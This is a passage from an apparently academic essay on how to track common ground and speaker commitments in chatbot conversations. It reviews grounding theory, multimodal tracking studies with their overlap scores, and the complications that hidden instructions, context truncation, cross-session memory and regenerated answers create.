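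Clark's account is mainly about showing understanding, which doesn't require agreement. A user who replies "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" has shown that they understood the model's claim, but they may still reject it. A tracker that treats every relevant reply as agreement will add disputed claims to the common ground.

Chatbots seem to do less of this work than people. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in logs of real conversations, models initiated clarification about a third as often as people. Early failures of grounding also predicted later breakdowns, although hard tasks might cause both. In the museum conversation, the model could have asked where the user had seen the Monday hours. It agreed instead, so the transcript doesn't show whether the user had a reason for the claim or only a vague memory.

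Models also let false presuppositions pass, as the e-reader conversation and the unanswerable maths problems in the last section showed. If a tracker treats a fluent reply as acceptance, it will record the user's mistakes as shared information. This is another reason to mark such claims as undisputed rather than accepted.

The standard theories also require each party to have beliefs about the other's beliefs. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, gives the example of hinting. On the usual account, a speaker who hints at something must believe it and believe that the hearer can work this out. Connolly sees nothing in the design of chatbots that justifies crediting them with such beliefs, yet they handle some hints well. Either the theories require too much or chatbots achieve the same result by other means. A developer can stay neutral on this question too, by treating the common ground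 as a prediction of what each party will take for granted in its next message.

The user's half of that prediction changes with experience. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian speakers talk to a chatbot in English on three consecutive days. The participants started with different ideas about what they shared with it. They tended to approach it as if it were human, then changed how they opened conversations, managed topics and repaired misunderstandings. A program that assumed the same starting common ground for every user would be wrong about some of them.

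In chat, one side often supplies the background alone. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, describe a user who tells a model to be a historian of trade routes and to write for a high school student. That message sets the model's role, the topic and the audience at once. Two people would usually leave much of this implicit and adjust it as they went. They suggest that models check their understanding more, with questions such as "Just to confirm, you want examples relevant to Southeast Asia?" This would also help a tracker, because the user's answer is much better evidence of acceptance than silence is.

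### Computing common ground from what people do

*Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a program meant to compute the common ground of people working on a task together. The data are recordings of groups of three who had to work out the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. The program sorts propositions into open questions, claims with some evidence and agreed facts. A statement turns an open question into a claim with some evidence, and an acceptance turns that claim into an agreed fact. For example, one participant says that the red and blue blocks look "fairly equal", and another answers, "yeah, I suppose." The program then counts it as agreed that the blocks weigh the same, although the example includes no reply from the third person.

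The researchers scored the program by how far its set of propositions, $A$, overlapped with the set derived from human annotations, $B$:

$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 1 means the sets are identical. The table shows the averages over the ten groups.

| What the program used | Evidence and agreed facts together | Agreed facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, tone, gestures and actions | 0.89 | 0.43 |
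| Words only | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The program identified the claims under discussion well but was poor at identifying which ones the group had accepted. Its scores in the middle column are inflated because it took the content of each utterance from the human annotations. It also used those annotations for the last column, so the gap between the two columns comes from recognising acceptance. People found this hard too, and the two annotators agreed only moderately on the moves, with a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

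*TRACE* (2025), a later system that shares only its name with the memory system in the fourth view, does the same job live, transcribing speech and detecting gestures as the group works. Its overlap for agreed facts was zero in three of four groups and 0.21 in the other. Giving it perfect transcripts raised the best score only to 0.25. When someone just says "yeah", the system records them as accepting the most recently stated proposition. Under that rule, a user in the museum conversation who answered "okay" to the model's first message would be recorded as accepting the café's opening time but not the Monday closure.

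Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, gave the participants different information. Three people each saw one side of a Lego structure and had to direct a fourth, who built it. The researchers' program infers beliefs from three axioms: "seeing is believing", "acting is believing" and "saying is believing". As soon as two people accept a proposition, the program records it as a shared belief, along with the names of those who hold it. If one of them then expresses doubt, the program removes only that person from the record.

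To test the axioms, the researchers compared the structure described by the inferred beliefs with the one on the table. The average overlap at the end of the task was 0.37. Language models that read the same annotations scored from 0.25, for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as a backup, to 0.67, for the small Qwen3-4B. Every method scored below 0.15 when measured turn by turn. The finished structure is an imperfect measure of common ground, since someone might have gone along with a block they privately thought was wrong.

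Chat is easier than these tasks in some ways. It usually has two parties, the words arrive as text, and nobody points at anything. Current models would probably also recognise acceptance better than the small classifiers in the block-weighing studies did. But chat lacks the nods and actions that helped the program in those studies, and it covers far more than the five weights discussed there.

Two ideas from this work apply to chat. First, Khebour and colleagues suggest adding a separate bank for each speaker, which is close to the third view. Second, actions can be good evidence of what someone accepts. A user who books a Tuesday ticket after reading "closed on Mondays" has probably accepted the claim. "Saying is believing" should become "saying is committing", because tracking commitments doesn't require knowing what the chatbot believes.

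### Where chat departs from the formal picture

The formal theories assume that both parties can see and remember the same conversation. This assumption fails in chat in several ways, but most of them cause more problems for the common ground than for separate lists of commitments.

| What happens in chat | Effect on the common ground | Do separate lists survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Replies can rest on information the user has never seen | Yes |
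| Text dropped from a long context | The user may remember a claim that the model can no longer read | Yes, if the program stores them elsewhere |
| Memory across sessions | The user may not know which old claims the model can still use | Yes, with a dated list for each user |
| Several answers to one question | The conversation splits into versions | Only with a list for each version |
| Silence | The user may not have read or accepted the reply | Yes |

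The company that runs a chatbot can give it instructions that the user never sees. Suppose a museum's instructions to its chatbot include Monday opening hours, but the model tells a user that the museum is "closed on Mondays". The model has ignored its instructions, but it hasn't contradicted itself, because the museum wrote them. A developer should therefore keep instructions off the model's list of commitments until the model repeats them to the user.

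When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the program running the chatbot may drop the oldest turns. Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe a chatbot that recommends one technical fix and later, when it can no longer read that advice, suggests a conflicting one. The user can still hold the chatbot to its first recommendation, so the claim should stay on the list of its commitments. Each entry should keep the original wording, because a summary that replaces old turns can lose qualifications. A judge could catch the same contradiction if the developer had saved the whole transcript, but the chatbot can't openly withdraw a claim unless that claim is back in the text it can read.

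**Memory across sessions.** Geurts treats a commitment as owed to a particular hearer, which is a reason to keep a separate list of commitments for each user and carry it from one session to the next. Even if the museum has replaced the underlying model between sessions, the new model should be given the old list, because the visitor was using the museum's chatbot both times. The list should include dates, since a different answer about opening hours may reflect a real change in the hours rather than a contradiction.

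A developer can have a model generate several answers and show only one. Fenoglio's point is that unread output has no standing, so it's sensible to leave the unseen answers off the list of the model's commitments. The case is harder if the user presses a button for another answer and sees "open" in place of "closed". Each version of the conversation is consistent, so separate lists would show no contradiction, but the user has seen both answers. A program should report this as a sign that the answer is unreliable, not as a self-contradiction within either version.

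Löhr repeats the usual view that unchallenged assertions become common ground, but a chat user who doesn't object may have skimmed the answer or closed the window. This doesn't affect the model's list of commitments, but it is a reason to change Farkas and Bruce's rule, which moves a claim from the individual lists to the common ground once everyone has accepted it. If the program copies the claim instead, a user who later objects can remove it from the common ground, and it will stay on the model's list.
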